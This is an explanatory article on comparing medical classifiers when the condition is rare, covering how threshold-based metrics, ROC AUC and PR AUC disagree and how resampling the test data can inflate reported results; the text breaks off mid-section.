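# Comparing classifiers on imbalanced medical data: why single metrics mislead and what multi-criteria ranking adds

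## Classifiers, rare conditions and the metrics used to compare them

A binary medical classifier is a computer model that uses data such as scans, blood results or a patient's history to sort patients into those it flags as having a condition and those it does not. Developers usually build several and choose one. To compare them, they run each model on data from patients whose diagnosis doctors have already established, then compute metrics, which are numbers that summarise how often, and in what way, the model was right.

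Comparing classifiers is harder when the condition is rare. Data are imbalanced when one group of patients greatly outnumbers the other, and the usual metrics can then each rank a different model first. Some researchers choose one metric and defend it. Others treat the metrics as criteria in a decision problem and merge them into one ranking, often with TOPSIS, a method that scores each option by how near it is to the best values in a table and how far it is from the worst. Still others want to choose between models based on the consequences of clinical mistakes. All of these approaches start from the same few counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

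### From a score to a yes or no

Most classifiers give each patient a score, often an estimated probability of disease, rather than a direct yes or no. Someone then picks a threshold, and patients who score above it count as positive. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) defines the classifier's output as 1 when s(x) > τ and 0 otherwise, where s(x) is the score of patient x and τ is the threshold.

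The model and the threshold are separate choices. Lowering the threshold makes the same model flag more patients, so it usually finds more of the sick ones but also raises more false alarms. A classifier with a chosen threshold is called an operating point. Only the operating point affects patients' care, because a score alone doesn't determine who has surgery.

A real case helps here. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before an operation, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, worked through its results on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. They used the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, though clinicians from different countries thought anything from 5% to 40% could be reasonable. At 10% the model flagged 578 women, and the counts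 fall into four cells:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 true positives (TP) | 164 false positives (FP) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 296 true negatives (TN) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

This is a confusion matrix. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the classifier's prediction, and "true" and "false" refer to whether that prediction was correct. The women in the left-hand column are the positive class, the patients who have the condition.

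### Five metrics from four counts

Each of the common threshold-based metrics divides one part of this table by another.

| Metric | Formula | ADNEX at 10% | Clinical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 414/434 = 95.4% | Of the patients who have the condition, what share does the classifier flag? |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 296/460 = 64.3% | Of the patients who don't have it, what share does the classifier leave alone? |
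| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 164/460 = 35.7% | Of the patients who don't have it, what share get a false alarm? |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | 414/578 = 71.6% | If the classifier flags a patient, how likely is the condition? |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | 710/894 = 79.4% | What share of all calls are right? |

The false positive rate is one minus specificity. Recall and precision are easier to confuse because both have the number of true positives as their numerator. Recall is the proportion of ill patients whom the classifier flags, while precision is the proportion of flagged patients who are ill. Van Calster and colleagues regard precision as the more clinically relevant of the two, because a doctor seeing a flagged patient knows the flag but not the diagnosis.

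Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, argue that sensitivity and specificity are not important to clinicians at all. That seems too strong, because a hospital deciding whether to adopt a screening tool will want to know how many cancers it would miss, which depends on its sensitivity (recall).

### ROC AUC

All five metrics change when the threshold moves. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC AUC, does not depend on any one threshold, and the standard account of its meaning comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. Their example used 109 CT images of patients with neurological problems, 51 abnormal and 58 normal. One reader rated every image from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The rating plays the part of the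 score, and any cut along the scale can serve as a threshold:

| Flag images rated | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 65% | 3% |
| 4 or 5 | 86% | 22% |
| 3 to 5 | 90% | 33% |
| 2 to 5 | 94% | 43% |

The ROC curve joins the points on a plot of recall against the false positive rate, including the two corners where the reader flags nothing and everything. The area under the curve is 0.893 here, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) write this area as the integral of the true positive rate, which is recall, over the false positive rate from 0 to 1.

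ROC AUC is also the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting half. Pairing each of the 51 abnormal images with each of the 58 normal ones gives 2,958 pairs. A pair counts as one point if the abnormal image has the higher rating, half a point if the ratings tie and nothing otherwise. The points total 2,642, and 2,642 / 2,958 is again 0.893.

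ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, so only the order of the scores matters. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its ROC AUC unchanged at 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, though, the altered model could never flag anyone, because no score could exceed 1%. A clinic therefore cannot determine from ROC AUC how a model will perform at the one threshold the clinic uses.

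### Which metrics move with prevalence

Prevalence is the share of patients in the data who have the condition. In the ADNEX study it was 49% (434/894). The confusion matrix shows why only some metrics depend on prevalence.

Recall uses only the left-hand column, while specificity and the false positive rate use only the right-hand one. If the researchers had recruited another thousand women with benign tumours, recall could not have changed, and specificity would have stayed about the same provided the new women resembled the original ones. ROC AUC is also stable because it compares pairs of patients, one from each column, so the relative size of the columns does not affect it.

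Accuracy and precision mix the columns. To see what this does to accuracy, take N patients and write p for the prevalence. There are p × N patients with the condition, and the classifier gets a share of them right equal to its recall. There are (1 − p) × N without it, and there the share is the specificity. Add the two groups of correct calls and divide by N:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

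For ADNEX this gives 0.485 × 0.954 + 0.515 × 0.643 = 0.794, which matches the direct count. Accuracy is therefore an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the proportions of patients with and without the condition, which do not depend on the classifier.

Grunau and Linn object to accuracy figures on just this ground, because researchers often fix the mix themselves when they recruit for a study. Their example is the exercise electrocardiogram as a test for coronary disease. In a study of 350 patients, 65% of whom had the disease, the test had a recall of 60%, a specificity of 91% and an accuracy of 71%. They then applied the same test to three groups of 1,000 patients with different levels of risk. The precision column below follows from their counts:

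| Prevalence | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 91% | 89.4% | 26% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% | 75.5% | 87% |
| 90% | 60% | 91% | 63.1% | 98% |

The test is the same in every row. As the disease becomes rarer, accuracy rises by 26 points and precision falls sharply. Accuracy rises only because this test's specificity is higher than its recall; if recall were higher, accuracy would fall.

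Precision follows its own formula, which is Bayes' theorem applied to the table:

precision = prevalence × recall / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

When the condition is rare, the second term in the denominator becomes much larger than the first. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of screening the general public for type 1 diabetes, which about 0.55% of people have, with a model whose recall and specificity are both 95%. Among 100,000 people, 550 have the disease and the model finds about 523 of them. It also flags about 4,970 of the 99,450 who don't. Fewer than one in ten of its flags are correct, even though the model scores highly on both within-class metrics.

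### What counts as imbalanced

Class imbalance means that one class is much larger than the other. No agreed cut-off separates balanced from imbalanced data, and medical datasets vary widely. The ADNEX data, with 49% in one class, are nearly balanced. *On the usage of artificial intelligence in leprosy care* (de Andrade, da Silva Rocha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies and listed the number of examples in each class. In one collection of skin images from Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, 131 of 1,709 (7.7%) showed leprosy. In another collection, 24 of 775 (3.1%) did. The positive class is usually the minority, but in a third dataset 368 of 396 images showed leprosy. That proportion largely reflects how the researchers gathered the images and is little guide to how common the disease is.

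RARE25 was a 2025 international competition on a rare condition. The task, described in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), was to detect early neoplasia (abnormal growth that can become cancer) in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. Of the 3,095 public images, 158 (5.1%) showed neoplasia. One team held back a fifth of these images for testing and reported 97.25% accuracy and 66% recall. Those figures are consistent with a test set of 619 images in which the model found 21 of 32 neoplasias and raised six false alarms. Recall had only about 5% of the weight in the accuracy formula, so missing a third of the neoplasias lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. When the team lowered the threshold to reach 90% recall, precision fell from 78% to 9%.

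### Imbalance in training and imbalance in testing

Developers fit a model on training data and measure its performance on test data, which the model has not seen. Either dataset can be imbalanced, and the consequences depend on which one is.

Models trained on imbalanced data usually do well on classes with many examples and poorly on scarce ones, as Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning*. Developers often try to correct this by duplicating rare cases, generating synthetic ones, or discarding some of the common cases.

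How much such rebalancing helps depends on what it changes. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, prove that altering only the class proportions cannot change the order in which the ideal score ranks patients. It multiplies everyone's odds of disease by the same constant. Going from 5% positives to 50%, for instance, multiplies the odds by 19, so a patient whose probability was 5% now scores 50%. Far more patients cross a fixed threshold, and recall and the false positive rate both rise, but ROC AUC stays put. A team could have got the same effect by moving the threshold. (The proof concerns the true probabilities. A model fitted to a small sample may well shift in less orderly ways.)

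Imbalance in the test data can change a classifier's measured performance without changing the classifier itself. Guéneau and colleagues show that at any fixed threshold, as the positive class in the test set gets rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged patients, so precision falls. Recall stays the same at that threshold.

De Andrade and colleagues write that class imbalance affects sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy, which seems to contradict this. Their claim is true of training data, where a model with too few positive examples may learn to miss them. In test data, imbalance only makes recall noisier. With 32 positive images, for example, one extra miss lowers recall by about three percentage points.

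The test set's prevalence may also differ from the clinic's. In RARE25, for example, the organisers worked with three prevalences. The training images were 5.1% positive, and the hidden test set, as collected, was about 12% positive. For the official scores, the organisers repeatedly drew samples with 100 normal images for every neoplasia, about 1% positive, to imitate routine surveillance. In the development phase, one team's model had an ROC AUC of 0.832 and a precision of 1.5% at 90% recall. On the full dataset without that adjustment, its ROC AUC was 0.820 and its precision 16.3%. The model ranked images about equally well both times, and the change in prevalence alone would produce roughly this tenfold increase in precision.

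### Ten models and one choice

Suppose a hospital team has trained ten models to find early cancer in endoscopy images, and the hospital will install just one. The team tests them all on the same patients and records each model's accuracy, recall, specificity, precision and ROC AUC. It could add more metrics, since Van Calster and colleagues discuss 32, including F1, which combines precision and recall. If one model scored best on every metric, the team could choose that one. More likely, one model has the best recall and another the best precision, perhaps only because their developers set different thresholds.

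## How the metrics come to disagree when disease is rare

Suppose the hospital team narrows its ten models to three candidates, A, B and C. It tests each on the same 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease (a prevalence of 2%). Each candidate has a fixed threshold, so each is a single operating point. A flags 40 patients, 20 of whom have the disease. B flags 300, of whom 120 have it, and C flags 1,160, of whom 180 have it.

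The other counts and the metrics follow from those counts. C, for instance, misses 200 − 180 = 20 patients with the disease and correctly classifies 9,800 − 980 = 8,820 patients as not having it. Its accuracy is therefore (180 + 8,820) / 10,000 = 90.0%, its precision 180 / (180 + 980) = 0.16, its recall 180 / 200 = 0.90 and its specificity 8,820 / 9,800 = 0.900.

| | A | B | C | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
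| True positives | 20 | 120 | 180 | 0 |
| False positives | 20 | 180 | 980 | 0 |
| False negatives | 180 | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| True negatives | 9,780 | 9,620 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 97.4% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.900 | 1 |

Classifier A has the best accuracy, precision and specificity of the three, but it misses nine in ten ill patients. C has by far the best recall, but it produces 980 false alarms. B comes second on every metric, so a team that chose by any single metric would never pick it, though many clinicians might want it.

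Liu and colleagues expect this kind of disagreement because each metric penalises errors differently. In the example, one more missed patient lowers recall by half a percentage point but accuracy by only a hundredth of a point.

### The flag-nobody baseline

The classifier in the last column of the table flags nobody, so it is useless, yet its accuracy equals A's. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, give the same warning for a condition that 1% of patients have, where calling everyone low-risk is 99% accurate. They conclude that the problem is accuracy as a measure, not imbalanced data in themselves.

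The tie with A is no coincidence. Compared with flagging nobody, each true positive turns a wrong call into a right one, and each false positive does the reverse:

accuracy = accuracy of flagging nobody + (true positives − false positives) / all patients

A's 20 true positives and 20 false positives cancel out, so it matches the baseline's accuracy. B makes 60 fewer correct calls than the baseline, which lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and C makes 800 fewer, which lowers it by 8 points. A classifier beats the baseline on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are correct (a precision above 0.50). This is hard to achieve for a rare disease. At 2% prevalence there are 49 patients without the disease for each patient with it, so recall would have to be more than 49 times the false positive rate.

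### One model at three thresholds

A, B and C look like three models, but they could be one. Each lower threshold would simply add the patients with the next-highest scores, so the 10,000 patients would fall into four bands:

| Patients, from highest score to lowest | Operating points that flag them | Patients with the disease | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 | A, B and C | 20 | 50% |
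| Next 260 | B and C | 100 | 38% |
| Next 860 | C | 60 | 7% |
| Remaining 8,840 | none | 20 | 0.2% |

The share with the disease falls from band to band, as it should when a model ranks patients sensibly. The three points also fit on one ROC curve, with false positive rates of 0.002, 0.018 and 0.100 and recalls of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. Connecting them in order with straight lines, starting at (0, 0) and ending at (1, 1), gives an area under the curve of about 0.92. All three would then have the same ROC AUC, so the team couldn't use it to choose between them.

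If the scores are accurate probabilities, the bands also show that A's threshold is between 38% and 50%, B's between 7% and 38%, and C's between 0.2% and 7%. Many analysts leave the threshold at 0.5, which would flag at most the first 40 patients, so even a good model would match A or flag even fewer patients. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues saw this in simulated data with 1% positives, where models using a threshold of 0.5 had a median recall of 0% and a median specificity of 100%.

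Comparing every model at a threshold of 0.5 can therefore make one look worse only because that threshold suits it less well. One remedy is to set each model's threshold so that all reach the same recall and then compare their precision, as the organisers of the RARE25 competition did at 90% recall.

Real results often show the pattern. Iacobescu, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Eltawil et al.*, tested six classifiers on answers to a US health survey in which about 8% of respondents had heart disease:

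| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.815 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.808 |
| Neural network | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.803 |
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.790 |
| Naïve Bayes | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.770 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.714 |

Accuracy falls and recall rises down the first five rows, just as they do from A to C. The top four ROC AUCs are within 0.025 of one another, so most of the gap in recall between XGBoost (0.47) and logistic regression (0.74) probably comes from their different thresholds. The metrics agree that k-nearest neighbours, in the last row, is worse than XGBoost, which beats it in every column. A classifier that flagged nobody would have been about 92% accurate, which is higher than all six.

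### Conflicts that thresholds cannot explain

Some metrics can disagree whatever threshold is chosen. PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Like ROC AUC, it summarizes a model's performance over all thresholds, but the two can rank models differently.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.7 million blood-glucose readings from intensive care, 1.85% of which were dangerously low. They trained one random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the original data and another after random undersampling, which discards examples from the larger class until the two classes are the same size. Undersampling raised ROC AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered PR AUC from 0.22 to 0.19.

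In the 10,000-patient example, the part of the ROC curve from the corner to B takes up less than 2% of the horizontal axis, because B's false positive rate is 0.018. The same stretch takes up 60% of the axis on the precision-recall curve, because B's recall is 0.60. A change that worsens the ordering of the 300 highest-scoring patients but improves the ordering of the other 9,700 can therefore raise the area under the ROC curve while lowering the area under the precision-recall curve. Which model is better then depends on how many alerts the ward can follow up. If it has time for only a few, the top of the list matters most.

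Liu and colleagues recommend PR AUC for skewed data because the false positive rate has such a large denominator that many false alarms barely change it. C's false positive rate is only 10%, but it raises more than five false alarms for every correct flag. PR AUC has to be compared with a baseline, which *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (Velarde, Weichert and colleagues, 2025) sets at the share of positives in the data. The glucose model's PR AUC of 0.22 is about twelve times its baseline. In another of Andersen and colleagues' datasets, on sepsis, the models had a PR AUC of 0.97 but a ROC AUC of only 0.70. Survival seems to have been the positive class, and 92.6% of patients survived, so the PR AUC baseline would have been about 0.93.

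### The same three points at other prevalences

So far the prevalence has stayed at 2%. To see the effect of changing it, it helps to rewrite the earlier formula for precision in odds, with the odds that a flag is correct on the left:

precision / (1 − precision) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [recall / false positive rate]

For C that last ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. At 50% prevalence the odds of disease are 1, so the odds of a correct flag are 9 to 1 and precision is 0.90. At 2% prevalence the odds of a correct flag fall to 9 to 49 and precision to 0.16. At 0.1% they fall to 9 to 999 and precision to about 0.01. In 10,000 patients, C would then find 9 of the 10 who are ill and raise 999 false alarms. Each point's recall and specificity stay the same throughout the table.

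| Prevalence | Precision of A, B, C | Accuracy of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 | 54.9%, 79.1%, 90.0% |
| 2% | 0.50, 0.40, 0.16 | 98.0%, 97.4%, 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | 99.7%, 98.1%, 90.0% |

Precision always puts A first, although the gaps nearly vanish in balanced data. The order on accuracy reverses. A leads when fewer than about 3% of patients have the disease, C leads above about 21%, and B leads in between. Two hospitals could test the same three candidates, both report accuracy honestly, and choose differently because one recruited sicker patients. (Balanced accuracy, a metric that gives both classes equal weight, always equals accuracy at 50% prevalence.)

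### What oversampling and class weights do

Developers whose model is near A often blame the imbalance in the training data and rebalance it. Random oversampling duplicates patients from the minority class. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates synthetic patients. It places each one at a random point on the line between a minority patient and one of that patient's nearest minority neighbours (usually chosen from five). Class weights make errors on the minority class count for more without changing the data. In the example, a weight of 49 on each of the 200 ill patients would act much like including each patient 49 times.

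In every case the model learns as if half of all patients were ill. Guéneau and colleagues proved that if only the class proportions change, everyone's odds of disease rise by the same factor. Here the factor is 49, so a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores is equivalent to a threshold of 2% on the old ones, which falls within the range for C. The developer sees recall rise from about 0.10 to about 0.90 and may think resampling improved the model, when it is the same model operating at a different point on its curve.

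Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. Logistic regression on the original data, with a threshold of 0.5, had a recall of 31% and a specificity of 96%. They then either lowered the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, or kept it at 0.5 and rebalanced the data. Both approaches raised recall to between 69% and 75% and lowered specificity to between 74% and 78%. ROC AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

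The models trained without rebalancing were well calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks closely matched observed frequencies. The rebalanced models overstated the odds of cancer roughly fourfold, as expected in theory, since the training set held 4.2 benign tumours for every malignant one. A doctor who read those scores as risks would refer too many women for specialist surgery.

Whether rebalancing can also improve the ranking of patients depends on the algorithm. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 kinds of dataset, 2,000 times each. These are the median ROC AUCs from one scenario with 2% positives:

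| Algorithm | No correction | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

So the gains are real for some algorithms, and large for the support vector machine. But no corrected model did better than logistic regression trained on untouched data, probably because the simulated data suited logistic regression. On real patients, the average gain disappears. Andersen and colleagues compared models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, and rebalancing lowered ROC AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and made the predicted risks less accurate. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes similar results from 1,566 models built on four health databases.

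Researchers disagree about how serious the damage to calibration is. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration often failed to repair it. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that one recalibration step removed the damage in tree-based models on five public datasets, with almost no loss in ranking performance. Part of the disagreement arises because the two studies recalibrated differently. Carriero and colleagues multiplied everyone's odds by a common factor, which can correct risks that are too high on average but not risks that are too extreme. Liu used standard methods that can also stretch or compress the scores. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* also suggests that the common factor falls short after SMOTE because synthetic patients change the characteristics of the minority class as well as its size.

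The simple correction seems to work for random undersampling. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a formula that converts the inflated scores back, and the corrected models generally did better than uncorrected ones in simulations and in data from a stroke trial. Few developers check whether they need the correction, and none of the 71 empirical studies in the SMOTE review reports a measure of calibration.

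### When the test set is resampled too

All of this assumes that the test patients are real and appear in their original proportions. *Predicting hypertension and identifying most important factors among married women in Bangladesh* (Das, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen otherwise. The study used survey data on 4,253 women, 23.1% of whom had hypertension, and compared twelve algorithms trained on the original data and again after each of six balancing methods. The best performer was ExtraTrees, a relative of the random forest, combined with SMOTE+ENN. After SMOTE, the ENN step (edited nearest neighbours) deletes patients whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the other class.

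On the original data, ExtraTrees had an accuracy of 0.78, a specificity of 1.00 and a recall of 0.04. It classified 524 of the 672 women in the test set correctly, four more than a classifier that flagged nobody would have. After SMOTE+ENN resampling, Das and colleagues report a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.83.

Those three figures are enough to work out the prevalence in the test set. A precision of 0.92 means odds of 11.5 that a flag is correct. Recall divided by the false positive rate is 0.95 / 0.17, or 5.6. The odds of disease must then be 11.5 / 5.6, about 2 to 1, so roughly two-thirds of the test women had hypertension. The study's own confusion matrices point the same way:

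| ExtraTrees, 672 test women | Original data | After SMOTE+ENN |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 6 | 440 |
| False negatives | 146 | 20 |
| False positives | 2 | 27 |
| True negatives | 518 | 185 |
| Women with hypertension | 152 (23%) | 460 (68%) |

Das and colleagues report 152 women with hypertension in one table and 460 in the other for the same test set of 672 women, and both counts can't be right. They write that they balanced only the training data and that the test set "remained untouched". The most likely explanation is that the test set with 460 cases also went through SMOTE+ENN, which left the training data 63% positive.

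Resampling the test data with SMOTE+ENN would inflate the results in two ways. First, it would raise the prevalence, and precision with it. Even if the recall of 0.95 and specificity of 0.83 were right, precision would be about 0.63 at 23% prevalence. Second, it would make the test patients easier to classify, because it deletes ambiguous women and adds synthetic ones who resemble their neighbours, some of whom may be in the training data. The patients must have become easier to classify for ROC AUC to rise from 0.71 to 0.95, since a change in prevalence can't explain that rise.

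The results for the other eleven algorithms support this reading. With the same SMOTE+ENN treatment, their precision was 0.30 to 0.35 and their ROC AUC was 0.63 to 0.71. The random forest's figures imply a test set with 23% positives. ExtraTrees seems to have ranked first because it was the only one evaluated on an easier test set.

A dispute over predicting heart disease shows how much such an error can change the choice of model. In 2024 Iacobescu and colleagues reported 99% accuracy for k-nearest neighbours, which classifies each patient by the most similar patients in the training data. Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, concluded that the team had applied SMOTE+ENN to the whole dataset before splitting it. When they rebuilt that procedure, k-nearest neighbours was 92% accurate,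 but its accuracy fell to 77% when they split first and resampled only the training part. Logistic regression's accuracy also fell, from 85% to 68%. It is much less able to exploit near-copies of individual patients, so the easier mix of patients in the resampled test set probably explains most of its fall.

Iacobescu and colleagues withdrew the near-perfect result but maintain that their broader comparison of classifiers holds. The six-row table above is their corrected version, and the classifier that previously ranked first now has the lowest ROC AUC in it.

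Resampling before the split can make models appear to perform well even on data with no signal. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, ran SMOTE on purely random data, where no model can beat chance. ROC AUC was about 0.5 when SMOTE was confined to the training data, but the models seemed to do far better than chance when it was applied before the split.

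This is relevant to the strongest claims for resampling. Gurcan and Soylu (2024), in *Learning from Imbalanced Data*, compared resampling methods on five cancer datasets and scored them on the mean of accuracy, F1 and ROC AUC. SMOTE+ENN averaged 98.19%, compared with 91.33% without resampling. That gain is far larger than any average gain Andersen and colleagues found. The three best methods all remove patients who are hard to classify. We would expect this ranking if such patients had also been removed from the test data, but the ranking alone doesn't prove that they were.

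Undersampling before the split creates no copies, but it still changes the prevalence. *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* (2026) carefully tries to keep information about the outcome out of the model, but it balances the whole dataset before setting aside a fifth of it for testing. The resulting precision applies to a population in which half the women have ovarian cancer.

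Some researchers balance the test set on purpose. *ConvNeXt–KAN* (2026), which stages Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, does this to make the results for each stage directly comparable, and it duplicates training images only after the split. This is a reasonable way to study how well a model separates the stages. For a yes-or-no classifier, a clinic can use the recall and specificity from such a test in the odds formula to calculate precision at its own prevalence, provided the test patients resemble the clinic's.

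## The view that one well-chosen metric is enough

Some researchers accept that metrics disagree but still want to rank classifiers by one number. They think the problem is the usual choice, accuracy, because it lets a useless classifier tie with classifier A. They would replace accuracy with a better metric and commit to it before seeing any results.

### The case for fixing one metric in advance

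A hospital team can commit in its protocol to installing whichever classifier scores highest on one named metric on next year's patients. Anyone with the four confusion-matrix counts for each classifier can then check the outcome. The team can also calculate beforehand how many patients it needs to detect a given difference, and state what would count as failure.

A team that reports ten metrics and decides afterwards which one matters can pick whichever favors the classifier it prefers. A developer could accurately cite precision to favor classifier A, or recall to favor classifier C. Naming the metric in advance prevents this, provided the team also fixes the thresholds in advance. Otherwise, it could adjust them until the chosen metric looked good.

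The case for a single metric is also practical. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiology, acknowledges that two or more measures describe a classifier better than one. But comparing two models on several measures at several thresholds is hard, so the guide uses ROC AUC, a single score that covers every threshold.

### Balanced accuracy, F1, MCC and PR AUC

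Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Its defenders like it because the proportion of patients in the test set who have the disease can't inflate it. For example, a classifier that flags nobody gets 0.50 at any prevalence.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. Classifier A has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.10, which gives an ordinary mean of 0.30 but an F1 of only 0.17. The formula does not include true negatives. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) counts this as a strength when the positive class is the minority, because thousands of easy negatives can't raise the score.

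The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the correlation between the flags and the diagnoses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the classifier's flags carry no information. Liu and colleagues cite Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, who argue that MCC is often more informative than accuracy or F1 because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. It is also symmetric, so swapping the labels "ill" and "healthy" leaves it unchanged. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* cautions that this symmetry makes MCC harder to interpret, and that its dependence on a threshold can make it unstable when positives are extremely rare.

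For the three candidates, these metrics come to:

| | A | B | C | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.35 | undefined, usually set to 0 |

A ranks last on all three metrics, so they correct the worst fault of accuracy. But they don't settle the choice between B and C, because C has the highest balanced accuracy while B has the highest F1 and MCC.

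For any classifier better than chance, MCC is the square root of (recall + specificity − 1) × (precision + negative predictive value − 1), where negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are healthy. C's first factor is 0.80, but its second is only 0.15 because so many of its flags are false alarms. B's factors are 0.58 and 0.39.

F1 and MCC depend on prevalence because precision does. If half the patients were ill, C would have an F1 of 0.90 and an MCC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 and 0.63 for B. C would then rank higher on both metrics, as it does on balanced accuracy at every prevalence.

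Software usually computes PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by setting the threshold at the score of each patient with the condition in turn and averaging the resulting precisions. Like ROC AUC, it can't distinguish A, B and C if they are the same model at three different thresholds.

### How PR AUC became the usual advice

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the best-known argument for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifier scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. Two of the classifiers had the same ROC AUC of 0.8, but the one that ranked more positives near the top had a higher PR AUC in both datasets.

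They also examined one point on the other classifier's ROC curve, where it found 500 of the 1,000 positives. It produced 160 false positives on the balanced data and 1,600 on the imbalanced data, so its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, although the point on the ROC curve stayed the same.

Saito and Rehmsmeier then re-tested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which code for short regulatory molecules. These are the results for three of them:

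| Program | ROC AUC, 6.9% positive | PR AUC, 6.9% positive | ROC AUC, 0.8% positive | PR AUC, 0.8% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.559 | 0.886 | 0.054 |

ROC AUC and PR AUC rank different classifiers first on both datasets. On the second, RNAmicro's ROC AUC of 0.886 might suggest good performance, but its PR AUC is only 0.054.

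At the time, few researchers used precision-recall curves. Saito and Rehmsmeier found 33 studies that had a binary classifier and a large imbalanced dataset. Of these, 22 used ROC curves and four used precision-recall curves. Over the following decade, using PR AUC became standard advice for imbalanced data.

### What the two areas weigh differently

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that advice. They start by writing both areas in the same form:

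ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR AUC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged share(t)]

Here t is a threshold, FPR(t) is the false positive rate at t, and flagged share(t) is the share of all patients who score above t. Both averages are over the scores of patients who have the condition.

The first formula restates the pairwise meaning of ROC AUC. When the threshold is one ill patient's score, the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients who score higher. The average of this rate over all ill patients is the chance that a random healthy patient scores higher than a random ill one. The second formula averages precision. Multiplying the false positive rate by (1 − prevalence) gives false alarms as a share of all patients, and dividing that by the share of patients flagged gives the share of flagged patients who are healthy.

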